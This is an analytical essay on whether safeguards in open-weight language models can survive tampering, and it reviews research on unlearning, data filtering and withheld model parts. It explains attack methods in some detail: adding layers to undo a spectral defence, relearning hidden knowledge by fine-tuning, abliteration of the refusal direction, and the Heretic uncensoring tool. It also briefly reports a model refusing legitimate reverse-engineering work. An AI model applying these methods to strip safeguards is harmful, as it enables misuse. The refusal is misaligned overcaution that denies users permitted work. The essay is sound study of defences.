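The attack uses the developer's trick in reverse. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the model's n layers. The attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) · n linear layers.

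Suppose that M is 1,000,000 and the attacker chooses k = 3. Three layers that each stretch by 100, the cube root of M, have the same combined effect as one layer that stretches by 1,000,000, but none of them stretches enough to ruin the training. The attacker adds two layers for each original one, which makes this part of the model about three times as large.

This trade-off favors the attacker. To bring M down to a tolerable level t, the attacker needs k = log M / log t. If t is 100, an M of one million requires k = 3, and an M of one trillion requires k = 6. When the developer makes the obstacle a million times larger, the attacker's model only doubles in size.

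Rosati and colleagues tested the rule on a Llama model with one modified layer. Adding one layer restored training when α was 10⁵, but 10⁶ required two added layers and 10⁹ required three. These additions left factors of about 316, 100 and 178, respectively. Every attempt that left a factor of 1,000 or more failed, so the model can apparently still be trained with a factor of a few hundred in a single layer.

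Modifying every layer makes the attack more expensive, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply together. On SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, the reported costs were:

| Developer's factor α | Increase in parameters needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 10⁵ | About 4 times |
| 10⁶ | About 6 times |
| 10⁷ | About 10 times |

The increases are relative to the model after SpecDef, which had already grown to 876 million parameters because of the inserted layers. The last increase is hard to reconcile with the reported total of 4.99 billion parameters, which is only about 5.7 times 876 million. The calculation leaves out some parts of the model, which may explain the gap. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

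These requirements are trivial for a small model. But a model like gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes, so a tenfold increase would bring it to 600 gigabytes, not counting the extra memory that training needs. That would stop many hobbyists, though not a company or a government. An attacker could also, in principle, reverse the increase after fine-tuning by merging consecutive linear layers, which are equivalent to a single layer. They could then share a copy of normal size, so only one person would need the hardware to fine-tune the larger model.

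### How far the limit reaches

Rosati and colleagues conclude that no method of slowing training can give a security guarantee. Their argument has two parts, and the second is weaker than the first.

The first part is the calculation above, which gives a number of layers that is always enough for an attack. This is an upper limit on what an attacker needs, and a less demanding attack may exist. They think one is unlikely in general, but merging the visible layers of SpecDef already looks like an example. A developer should therefore not assume that every attacker needs 10 times the parameters.

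The second part is the claim that the first covers every useful way of slowing training. Rosati and colleagues prove that changing the singular values is the only way to raise the curvature without limit, if the input data are bounded and the model's other components cannot amplify numbers, or changes in them, without bound. Standard language models roughly satisfy these conditions, though the components that normalise numbers or compare words with each other must meet some technical requirements. A developer could design a model that violates the conditions, but it might be hard to train in the first place.

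Besides curvature, the formula for the number of steps contains one other quantity, d, the distance to the parameters that the attacker wants. Rosati and colleagues set d aside because a pre-trained model usually starts close to whatever fine-tuning requires, and because earlier attempts to increase the distance had failed. They also reject trapping the attacker at a bad set of parameters, because such traps are rare and hard to construct. They reject hiding the direction of improvement because other researchers have easily defeated defences that do this.

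These are reasonable grounds for pessimism, but not a proof. The argument about distance is weakest for a model that never learned the dangerous subject. Splitting layers makes a model trainable again but can't supply facts the model lacks, so the theorem doesn't show that data filtering will fail.

### Preventing accidents and stopping adversaries

Rosati and colleagues still see a use for defences that an expert can undo. They distinguish a "safety regime", in which nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from a "security regime", in which somebody is.

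A model can accidentally lose its refusals when it is fine-tuned on harmless data. In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35 after such fine-tuning (lower is safer). A defence called CRL reduced the average to 0.26, but it gave no protection against malicious attacks, where the average was 0.85 with or without it.

Hossain and colleagues found a larger difference when they weakened an attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of the data harmful. A careless company might do something similar by training a model on customer conversations without removing the abusive ones. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced the resulting score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Every tuned defence still allowed a score of at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

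A careless company doesn't search through 40 settings or add layers to the model, so making the model slightly harder to modify may be all the protection it needs. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes an attacker who understands the defence. SpecDef would also prevent the accident, but only by preventing the company from training the model at all.

For the security regime, Rosati and colleagues expect a large training cost to deter only people with little skill or money. They say it would not stop a state trying to develop weapons, and they suggest that future work look at hardware attestation and encryption. Both would again require the developer to withhold something from whoever holds the model.

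## Dangerous knowledge that is hidden, missing or withheld

An attacker who removes a model's refusals usually doesn't teach it anything new. Rosati and colleagues undid the safeguards of gpt-oss-20b in as few as 70 training steps, training only a small set of added parameters in a single layer. A model can't learn much chemistry or biology in a run that short, so the attacker gets knowledge the model already had.

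Part of the modification problem is therefore a secrecy problem in another form. The developer is trying to keep information from someone who already has it in a file, and changing the parameters is the attacker's way of getting it out. The difficulty of doing so depends on where the information is:

| | Where the knowledge is | How the developer does this | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
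| Hidden | In the published parameters | Refusal training and most unlearning | Bring it out |
| Missing | Nowhere in the model | Data filtering | Find it elsewhere and teach it to the model |
| Withheld | In a part of the model that only the developer has | Training the dangerous knowledge into a removable part | Steal that part, or teach the knowledge again |

Hidden knowledge is like an encrypted film in that the holder has it but can't use it directly. Reading the film requires a 128-bit key, but refusal training and unlearning hide knowledge without a key, so an attacker needs only a kind of training that brings it out.

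### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives an exact definition of removal, using the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948 as an example. Suppose a developer trains a model and then makes it unlearn this date. Suppose also that, in a world where the organization was founded in 1949, the developer trains another model and makes it unlearn the date in the same way. If unlearning really removes the fact, the two models' parameters should differ only by the ordinary randomness of training, and nobody could work out the true year from either set.

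Let Y be the correct answer, θ the trained parameters and U the unlearning method. The method removes the fact completely if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I measures how much the parameters reveal about the answer. This is the same kind of quantity that Clarkson and Schneider used to measure leaks of secret information, so successful unlearning is a form of confidentiality. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the organization does could rule out a founding date a million years ago, whatever the developer removed.

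Developers can't train a second model in a world with different facts. As a practical substitute, they can compare the effort needed to restore the knowledge with the effort needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it. If the two are about the same, the knowledge is missing, or effectively missing. If restoring it takes much less effort, it was hidden. They can also give both models the same training and compare their scores.

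One of Deeb and Roger's experiments allows this comparison with facts that no model could have seen before. They made up names and birth years at random and trained only the first half of a model's layers on them, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to stop giving the right answers, so the facts had to remain in the first half. The score fell to 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

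Finally, the researchers retrained the model on some of the birthdays and tested it on others, and its score quickly rose to 83%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after similar retraining. The birthdays were made up, so knowing one doesn't help a model work out another. The gap of about 52 percentage points must therefore come from knowledge that was already in the parameters.

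### Facts that return together

In their main experiment, Deeb and Roger applied the same idea to real unlearning methods. They took sets of 785 facts that a Llama model with eight billion parameters had mostly learned in pre-training, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and made the model unlearn all of them. The attacker then received 628 of the facts, fine-tuned the model on them, and tested it on the other 157.

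Unlearning tends to train a model to withhold answers in general, so training it on some of the hidden facts can make the rest accessible too. This gives attackers information they never had, which makes it much more worrying than an attack that only feeds the model facts they already have.

They tested three methods. One raised the model's error on the facts while keeping its error on other text low, another disrupted its internal calculations on the unwanted subject, and the third trained it on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. They then calculated

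recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, for example, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have recovered only 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there. On the set of historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened the second method until the model's accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%, but retraining still brought back many of the dates.

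The ordinary methods gave a different result on the made-up birthdays, where two of the three had a recovery rate below 35%. If the original model scored 90%, a model that knew none of the birthdays and scored 31.2% would also have a rate of about 35%, so these two methods may have removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by a short round of fine-tuning are less deeply embedded than facts from pre-training, and so are easier to erase. They warn that researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts will overestimate how well it works.

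The test can prove that knowledge was hidden, but not that it is gone. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and then recovering some facts would not help recover the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it doesn't work for a skill like programming, where learning one part always helps with the rest.

Unlearning methods have not clearly improved since late 2024. In a relearning experiment published by Rosati and colleagues in February 2026, none of the nine defences added after training lasted more than about 66 steps on average at the attacker's best learning rate. Gradient difference, the first method Deeb and Roger had tested, lasted about 50. Like Deeb and Roger, Rosati and colleagues trained on some questions and tested on others, but with looser controls. They used 1,020 questions from the WMDP benchmark for training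 and 255 for testing. Some WMDP questions depend on the same piece of information, so Deeb and Roger had considered the full benchmark unsuitable for this purpose and removed the overlap before using it. Some of the apparent recovery in the newer experiment may therefore be new learning.

### Training a model that never reads the dangerous texts

Deeb and Roger dismissed data filtering as impractical because the datasets are so large. Ten months later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reported filtering a dataset of about 410 million documents with less than 1% of the computation that they spent on training. Their method saves effort by reading most documents only superficially:

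1. A language model goes through 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and lists their specialised terms. After some pruning, the list has 6,178 entries.
2. A simple program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, stay in the dataset.
3. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it considers dangerous.

The researchers trained three models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). One model had no filter. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pre-training documents. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in the main phase of training but used the classifier in a shorter final phase, where it kept about half of the flagged documents.

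In tests, the word search caught about 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless, including a lot of legitimate medicine and biology. Losing that harmless material barely affected general ability. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered one, and did slightly better on three tests of common sense and reading.

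Measuring what the models knew about dangerous biology was harder. O'Brien and colleagues found that someone could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions just by always choosing the longest answer. They gave three other language models the answer choices without the questions, and all three picked correctly on 405 of the 1,273. The results for these guessable questions and for the rest were:

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
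|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

On the 868 harder questions, filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. In a stricter version of the test, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, without showing it the choices together. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on this version, while the filtered models scored at about chance. The filtered models' remaining advantage on the ordinary version probably comes partly from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

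### How much training the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same sensitive documents that had supplied the word list, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted better than the alternatives in nearly every comparison. The exception was an attack that manipulated the model's internal values while it answered multiple-choice questions, though this attack failed in the stricter version of the test. The UK AI Security Institute, which collaborated on the study, describes filtering as potentially more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training.

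A second experiment helps separate hidden from missing knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had so little to do with biological threats that it could hardly have taught them the subject. Scores on dangerous biology rose quickly in the unfiltered models that had been through circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal calculations on harmful text. The filtered models' scores did not rise. Circuit breaking had apparently hidden the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the models.

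At ten thousand steps, the attack is far longer than most earlier attacks of this kind, but it used only about 0.2% as much processor time as training one of the models. It took 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, while the training took about 15,600 processor-hours on slightly older processors.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the bigger obstacle. A handful of examples, or even unrelated text, can revive hidden knowledge, but an attacker has to find missing knowledge before teaching it to the model. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and contain only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker could need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to get good training data, though nobody has properly studied how data quality affects the result.

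### Why another attack succeeded in 126 steps

In Rosati and colleagues' relearning experiment, the strongly filtered model resisted relearning much less well than the 10,000-step result would suggest. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, it passed the 60% target after about 126 steps. At 10⁻⁵, it had reached only 47.6% when the attack ended after 510 steps.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text, whereas Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the benchmark itself. Each of their steps used six questions, so 126 steps covered about 756. It would be surprising if 756 multiple-choice questions could teach a model a branch of biology that was missing from its training data.

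The final score also suggests that the attack did more than restore what the filter had removed. The filtered model ended at 61.8% on the full benchmark, compared with 52.8% before any attack for the unfiltered model, which was trained on all the dangerous documents.

A likely explanation is that the attack partly taught the model how to take this particular test. Suppose training on the benchmark's questions raised the filtered model's score on the guessable ones from 49% to 90% and changed nothing else. These questions make up 32% of the benchmark, so the overall score would rise by about 13 points, from 40% to 53%. The model would then need to gain only about 10 points on the other questions to reach 60% overall. Overlap between the training and test questions could supply some of that gain.

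General practice with multiple-choice questions is not enough to explain the result. O'Brien and colleagues had trained the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 other questions, after removing any that might teach it the filtered biology, and its score on the 868 harder questions rose by only two points. If test-taking skill explains the result, the model must have learned habits specific to this benchmark.

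The learning rate may also matter. O'Brien and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is between the rate at which the later attack succeeded and the rate at which it failed. A higher rate might have made their attack more effective. Questions and answers may also teach a model faster than scientific papers do, in which case an attacker could turn papers into questions and get much further than the original test implied. O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks would probably extract more from their models than theirs did.

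Differences between the models also complicate the comparison with unlearning. The filtered model withstood more training steps than the nine other defences, even though it started closer to the target, at 40.8%. But the other defences protected versions of Llama, while the filtered model has a different design and was trained on far less text. A model that learns slowly would take more steps to reach the target even if filtering had no effect.

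The February test lacked a control, the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained alongside the filtered one. If the unfiltered model reached 60% in 20 steps under the same attack, the filter would account for most of the difference. If it took 100 steps, the filter would account for very little. O'Brien and colleagues have published both models, so someone could run the comparison with little compute, preferably using the harder questions and the stricter format. Until then, the February result shows that filtering doesn't stop someone from raising a model's benchmark score by training on the benchmark, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could restore useful knowledge of biology that quickly.

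Outsiders can't compare most commercial models with otherwise identical models trained on unfiltered data, so it is hard to tell how much knowledge filtering has kept out of them. The UK AI Security Institute says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering harmful material from their training data, but that they have not made public the details of their methods or how well they work.

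### When the attacker supplies the information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they were also given the abstract that contained the answer. A search tool has roughly the same effect, because the software adds the text it finds to the prompt.

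Circuit breaking did much better on this test. It impaired the models' use of biological information even when the answer was in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering, which keeps the facts out of the training data.

However, circuit breaking only hides the model's ability to understand a biology paper, and fine-tuning can restore it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts in the prompt, none of the defences held, including the combination. Fine-tuning restored the hidden ability, and the abstracts provided the missing facts.

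How much this helps an attacker depends on what they could have done without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find dangerous information, a person can search for it directly. This is less reassuring if the model can explain a difficult paper, combine several papers, or find mistakes in a plan. Their models were weak by current standards and were not trained as chatbots. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, about one-seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b. A more capable model might get much more out of the same documents and work out some of the missing facts itself.

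Filtering also works poorly against behaviour that doesn't require much knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained on data without toxic or harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and did considerably worse than that model when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers. They suggest that filtering can block precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or complying with harmful requests.

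An ability missing from a model is only as hard to restore as it is to teach. Teaching a model virology takes a large collection of texts, but a few examples can teach it to be rude, so leaving rudeness out of the training data achieves little.

In addition to filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the model false biology. They had another language model rewrite the sensitive documents with invented facts, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This slightly slowed the fine-tuning attack as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on many other tests the models did better on dangerous biology than models with filtering alone. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess, and that facts invented separately for each document did not form a coherent false belief.

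### Keeping part of the model back

Filtering also leaves the developer without a model that has the dangerous knowledge. A company that wants to offer advanced virology to approved laboratories but publish a model without it would have to train two models. Several researchers have instead tried to confine the dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove before release.

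*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this by dividing the parameters into two groups before training, θ_retain and θ_forget, and treating two kinds of text differently:

- On dangerous text, the model runs as usual, but the training step changes only θ_forget. The update to θ_retain is zero.
- On ordinary text, the developer sets θ_forget to zero while the model runs, so that θ_retain learns to manage without it.

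At the end, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero. The first rule keeps dangerous text from changing the parameters that remain. The second keeps ordinary abilities from depending on θ_forget, because removing it would then damage the published model.

An earlier method, called gradient routing, blocked the error signal at the model's internal values. *Beyond Data Filtering* argues for blocking it at the parameters instead, because blocking it partway through the model also distorts the updates to all the other parameters and still lets some of the dangerous text influence parameters that are supposed to stay clean.

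*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The method reserves certain experts for hazardous knowledge. Hazardous text updates only those experts, and ordinary text updates only the others. For ordinary text, the developer sets the router's score for the reserved experts to −∞ so the router cannot choose them.

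This second method moves knowledge that the model already has, which makes it more like unlearning. According to the paper, hazardous knowledge in the original experts "loses its support and decays". But much of the model stays frozen during the process, including the parts that relate words to each other and any experts that every token passes through, so any hazardous knowledge in those parts presumably remains. Knowledge in the other experts could also still be there but have become hard to reach, as happened in the models that Deeb and Roger tested.

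Even if one part of a model can be removed, the rest may still hold dangerous knowledge. The test is again whether the published part relearns the dangerous text faster than a model that never saw it. Outsiders have had little chance to run this test. Rosati and colleagues left the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* out of their experiment because no trained model was publicly available.

If withholding removes the knowledge completely, the holder is in the same position as someone with a filtered model. They can teach the model the knowledge again or supply it in the prompt, but they can't extract it from the file. Withholding therefore protects against the holder no better than filtering does. Its advantage is that the developer keeps the full model.

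The developer still has to keep the withheld part secret, but this is much easier than protecting a film studio's secrets. A Blu-ray player contains its keys, and a key-locked model has to be decrypted somewhere on the user's machine. The withheld part isn't on the user's machine at all, even in encrypted form, so probing the hardware can't reveal it. An attacker would have to break into the developer's systems or bribe an employee.

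The developer could run the complete model on its servers for approved users and monitor their queries. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler version for models that run only on a company's servers. The company trains a filtered model, keeps the sensitive documents in a separate database, and connects the two only for users it trusts. This works because the model can use whatever information is in its prompt, which is also what undermines filtering in open-weight models. In either arrangement, approved users could leak what they learn or train another model on the answers.

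People who rely on open-weight models would also be worse off. A vaccine laboratory that wanted to keep its work on its own computers would have a model that lacked knowledge of the laboratory's field, and would have to either teach it the subject or send questions to the developer.

A withheld part would also be valuable to steal, because everything else needed to use it is already public. If someone posted a stolen copy online, anyone could attach it to the published model, and the developer could not withdraw either.

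## Where the older technologies make model protection look too easy

The successes among the older systems suggest an optimistic forecast for released models:

1. Some consoles, payment cards and DRM systems resisted the people who owned them for years.
2. Someone who downloads a model is the same kind of attacker, with the whole thing in their possession and as much time and privacy as they want.
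3. So a well-designed safeguard in a released model can also last for years.

The premises are roughly true. The Xbox One's protection lasted about twelve years, and a person with a model file can work on it as freely as a person with a console. But the conclusion follows only if consoles and cards resisted attack for reasons that also apply to models. Their resistance depended more on what the defender had withheld than on the attacker.

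### What the lasting systems had

The payment card, probably the most successful of these systems, has three advantages. It depends on a secret that the holder can't read, the bank can refuse a forged payment, and the bank can replace a leaked key. Other systems have some of these advantages, or weaker versions of them.

| | A secret the holder can't read | Something that can refuse | A way to replace what leaks |
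|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | The key in the chip | The bank | A new card with a new key |
| Xbox One | Microsoft's signing key | The console's boot ROM | New keys for each software version, but no new boot ROM |
| Blu-ray | The player's device keys | New discs, which a revoked player can't open | New key blocks, on later discs only |
| Ordinary open-weight model | None | Nothing on the holder's machine | None |
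| Encrypted model in an enclave | The parameters, if the enclave holds | The developer's server, which can withhold the decryption key | New keys, for later models only |
| Open-weight model with a part withheld | The withheld part | The developer's server, when someone wants to use that part | New passwords for users, but no remedy if someone steals the part |

The two hybrid releases at the bottom restore some of the advantages, but only for what the developer withholds. If the developer withholds only part of the model, the published part is as exposed as any other open-weight model.

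A developer can also have these advantages for a while and then give them up. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, describe how the company released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI let more people use it through its servers, and finally the company published the weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news article, dates the announcement to 14 August 2026 and the publication of the weights to 28 August. Z.AI had said it wanted to harden the model first because the model had become better at finding security holes than planned.

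For those two weeks, Z.AI could refuse a request or fix a safeguard for every user at once. A month after Z.AI published the weights, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, so an independent replication would be useful. If they are right, Z.AI can no longer correct the problem in the copies people already have.

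### How much work an attack takes

Breaking a console or a copy-protected program usually begins with reverse engineering, working out what a program does from its compiled code. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) describes this as labour-intensive work that depends on expertise. Much of it is also specific to one target. The bug that broke the PlayStation 3's loaders was no help against an Xbox, and Gaasedelen had to find the timings for his voltage attack on one version of one console.

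The same public software can fine-tune models from many different companies. An attacker doesn't need to know where in the file a safeguard is, because training determines which parameters to change.

Another common method, abliteration, doesn't even need examples of harmful answers. The attacker runs the model on harmful and harmless requests and compares its internal values. The difference gives a direction, r, that goes with refusing. The attacker then replaces each matrix W that writes to those values with

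W − r rᵀ W,

where r has length 1. The altered matrix can no longer push the internal values in the direction of refusal. The recipe is the same for any model that represents refusal in roughly this way.

Until late 2025, uncensoring an open-weight model required a working knowledge of how language models are built, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs. A program called Heretic then reduced the job to a single command. One person used it on models from 72 families in 79 days.

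### AI agents that take programs apart

AI agents can now do reverse engineering too, which may be reducing this difference in labour, but they are still worse at it than human experts. In April 2026, *CREBench* (2026) tested eight models on 432 small cryptographic programs. The best model averaged 64 points out of 100, compared with 92 for human experts.

Doria and colleagues tested nine models on two other small programs, which 48 people had analysed for an earlier study. Three of the models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, scored 6.6 to 6.8 out of 7 on one program and 6.0 to 6.2 on the other. The ten people who scored best relative to the time they took averaged 6.7 and 5.5. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while those ten people took 75 minutes for the first and 47 for the second. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so its developer can't stop anyone from using it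 for this kind of analysis.

Copy-protected software is a harder target because its makers try to confuse anyone reading it. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, so that no model could have seen them in training. They protected most of the programs with techniques like those in commercial products, such as decrypting code only when it was needed, checking the program for changes, or fetching a new key from a licence server for each run.

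Protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, although each point cost 1.5 times as much. These averages leave out runs that produced no gradable result, and Astra had many of those because it often refused the work on safety grounds. In a separate test without those refusals or a spending limit, it fully solved 88% of the programs per attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Some of the researchers work for the companies whose models they tested, and the programs are private, so outsiders can't check them.

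The objection is therefore right about protection that relies on making software hard to read. But this weakens the optimistic forecast, because older protection held up partly because skilled people were scarce, and copy protection released today may not last as long as similar protection did ten years ago.

However, an agent's ability to read code faster doesn't remove the advantages in the table. An agent can't find Microsoft's signing key or a payment card's key by studying a program, because neither key is in any code it can read. An ordinary open-weight model has neither these advantages nor the delay that a shortage of experts used to provide.

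### Altered models in circulation

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. In a talk the following year, Mantas Mazeika, who developed TAR with Tamirisa and colleagues, said he thought people had removed its safeguards within a week. He pointed out that those safeguards had been quite robust against prompt-based attacks. NIST (2026) drew the same distinction for GLM-5.2. The model seemed to resist manipulative prompts better than the other Chinese open-weight models NIST had evaluated, but people who host it themselves can still circumvent its safeguards.

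Two groups have tried to count the altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models. The number of new ones grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025, and the site had flagged only about 17% of the total as violating its content policy.

10a Labs covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, plus 8,164 repackaged versions of such models. The two studies' totals are similar, but they don't confirm each other because the methods and periods were different. 10a Labs also used a language model to classify its search results and didn't check the classifications against human judgments. The counts are good evidence that altered models are common, but not of their exact number.

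An altered model won't necessarily answer every request. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The counts also don't show how often people use these models to do harm. The evidence of harm is clearer for image generators. In a November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that modified open-weight models had become the most common tools for creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

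The PlayStation 3's attackers thought the console went unbroken for so long partly because few skilled people had wanted to break it. Many people, however, want a model without refusals, often for reasons that have nothing to do with weapons. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using altered models, 37% were general chatbots, and it classified 25% as explicitly malicious. If someone removes a model's refusals because they want help writing fiction, and then shares the altered model, malicious users don't have to remove the refusals themselves.

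### Why one altered copy serves everyone

Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. They stress that the groups interact, because ordinary users can download what a professional team has altered. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable attacker who is willing to share the result.

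A simple calculation shows how different this is from a payment card. Suppose that 1,000 people each attack their own card and that each has a 1% chance of success. About ten cards will fail, and the other 990 people will have nothing. Now suppose that the same people attack a model with the same chance of success, and that anyone who succeeds publishes the result. The probability that all of them end up with an altered model is

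1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is unrealistic if everyone uses the same tools, but the chance stays high even if only a few hundred attempts are independent. Films spread in the same way once someone has made an unprotected copy. Console attacks are between the two. People can share instructions and software, but with an attack like Gaasedelen's, each owner still has to tamper with their own machine.

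Volunteers repackage altered models in compressed formats that run on laptops and other ordinary computers, which makes the models easier to share. Originals in the 10a Labs survey averaged 2.4 such versions each, and three accounts produced 52% of these versions. Other people made about 1,800 repackaged versions of one person's 192 altered models. Most users choose from a small number of files. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, altered models averaged 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% had more than 10,000. Downloads of models in general are even more concentrated. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads.

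Because the supply is this concentrated, a website could affect a large share of it by removing a few accounts. But that would not remove the copies people already have. The account that had produced 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, and 10a Labs says copies of those models remain elsewhere.

### No recall and no new keys

The Blu-ray licensing body can issue new keys after a leak, so it keeps some power over customers, who need players that can open future films. Microsoft had similar power over Xbox owners who wanted new games or online play.

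A published model is complete, so anyone who has a copy needs nothing more from the developer. The developer can add any better safeguard it finds to the next model, but an attacker can keep using the old one. Tse and colleagues note that even a fix for an existing open-weight model works only if its users choose to install it. A hospital might install the fix, but an attacker won't.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, after releasing a closed model, developers can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Developers who publish the weights give up these options permanently. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can start with a closed model and publish its weights later, but can't reverse publication.

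An open-weight safeguard therefore has to resist every attack anyone invents while the model is still useful to attackers. Testing it against every attack known on release day covers only some of the attacks it will face. Heretic, for example, works on models that were released before it existed.

### Who a higher cost still stops

People who favour imperfect safeguards reply that most potential attackers are not experts. A safeguard that an expert can remove might still stop someone who is careless, impatient or short of equipment.

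More people seem to alter models when doing so takes less effort. In the 22 months before the tool Heretic appeared, people published about 89 original altered models a month. In the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of people who had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Some of this rise may come from the search method, since models made with a named tool are easier to find by keyword, but a nearly fourfold increase suggests that the difficulty had been holding people back.

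But it had held back the people who alter models more than the people who use them. New applications built on altered models had already grown from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. That growth began in mid-2025, before Heretic, and 10a Labs links it to Ollama, a service that lets people download and run a model with one command. Users were apparently limited by how easily they could get an altered model, and a stronger safeguard makes that harder only if it stops everyone from publishing one.

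Large models are also hard to alter and run because of their size. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes to run. The weights of Kimi K3, which requires a server with several GPUs, take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk of someone altering and running the largest models to come mostly from well-resourced attackers. But this protection comes from the model's size rather than the safeguard, and it weakens as hardware improves or people compress the model.

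Someone without such a server has to rent one or use a hosting service, and the host can refuse. For the largest models, this partly restores one of the payment card's advantages, but only if every suitable host is willing to refuse. Some companies openly sell access to altered models. Venice.ai, for example, commissioned one and charges 20 cents per million input tokens for one of its uncensored products.

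The case for making models harder to modify is therefore strongest where people can't simply use a modified model that someone else has shared. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data has to do the work itself, so a safeguard that survives ordinary fine-tuning protects the company from removing it by accident. Delay can also be useful if defenders use the time. Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models were widely available. An open-weight safeguard that reliably lasted a few months might give defenders the same kind of head start, but nobody has yet shown that any safeguard lasts that long.

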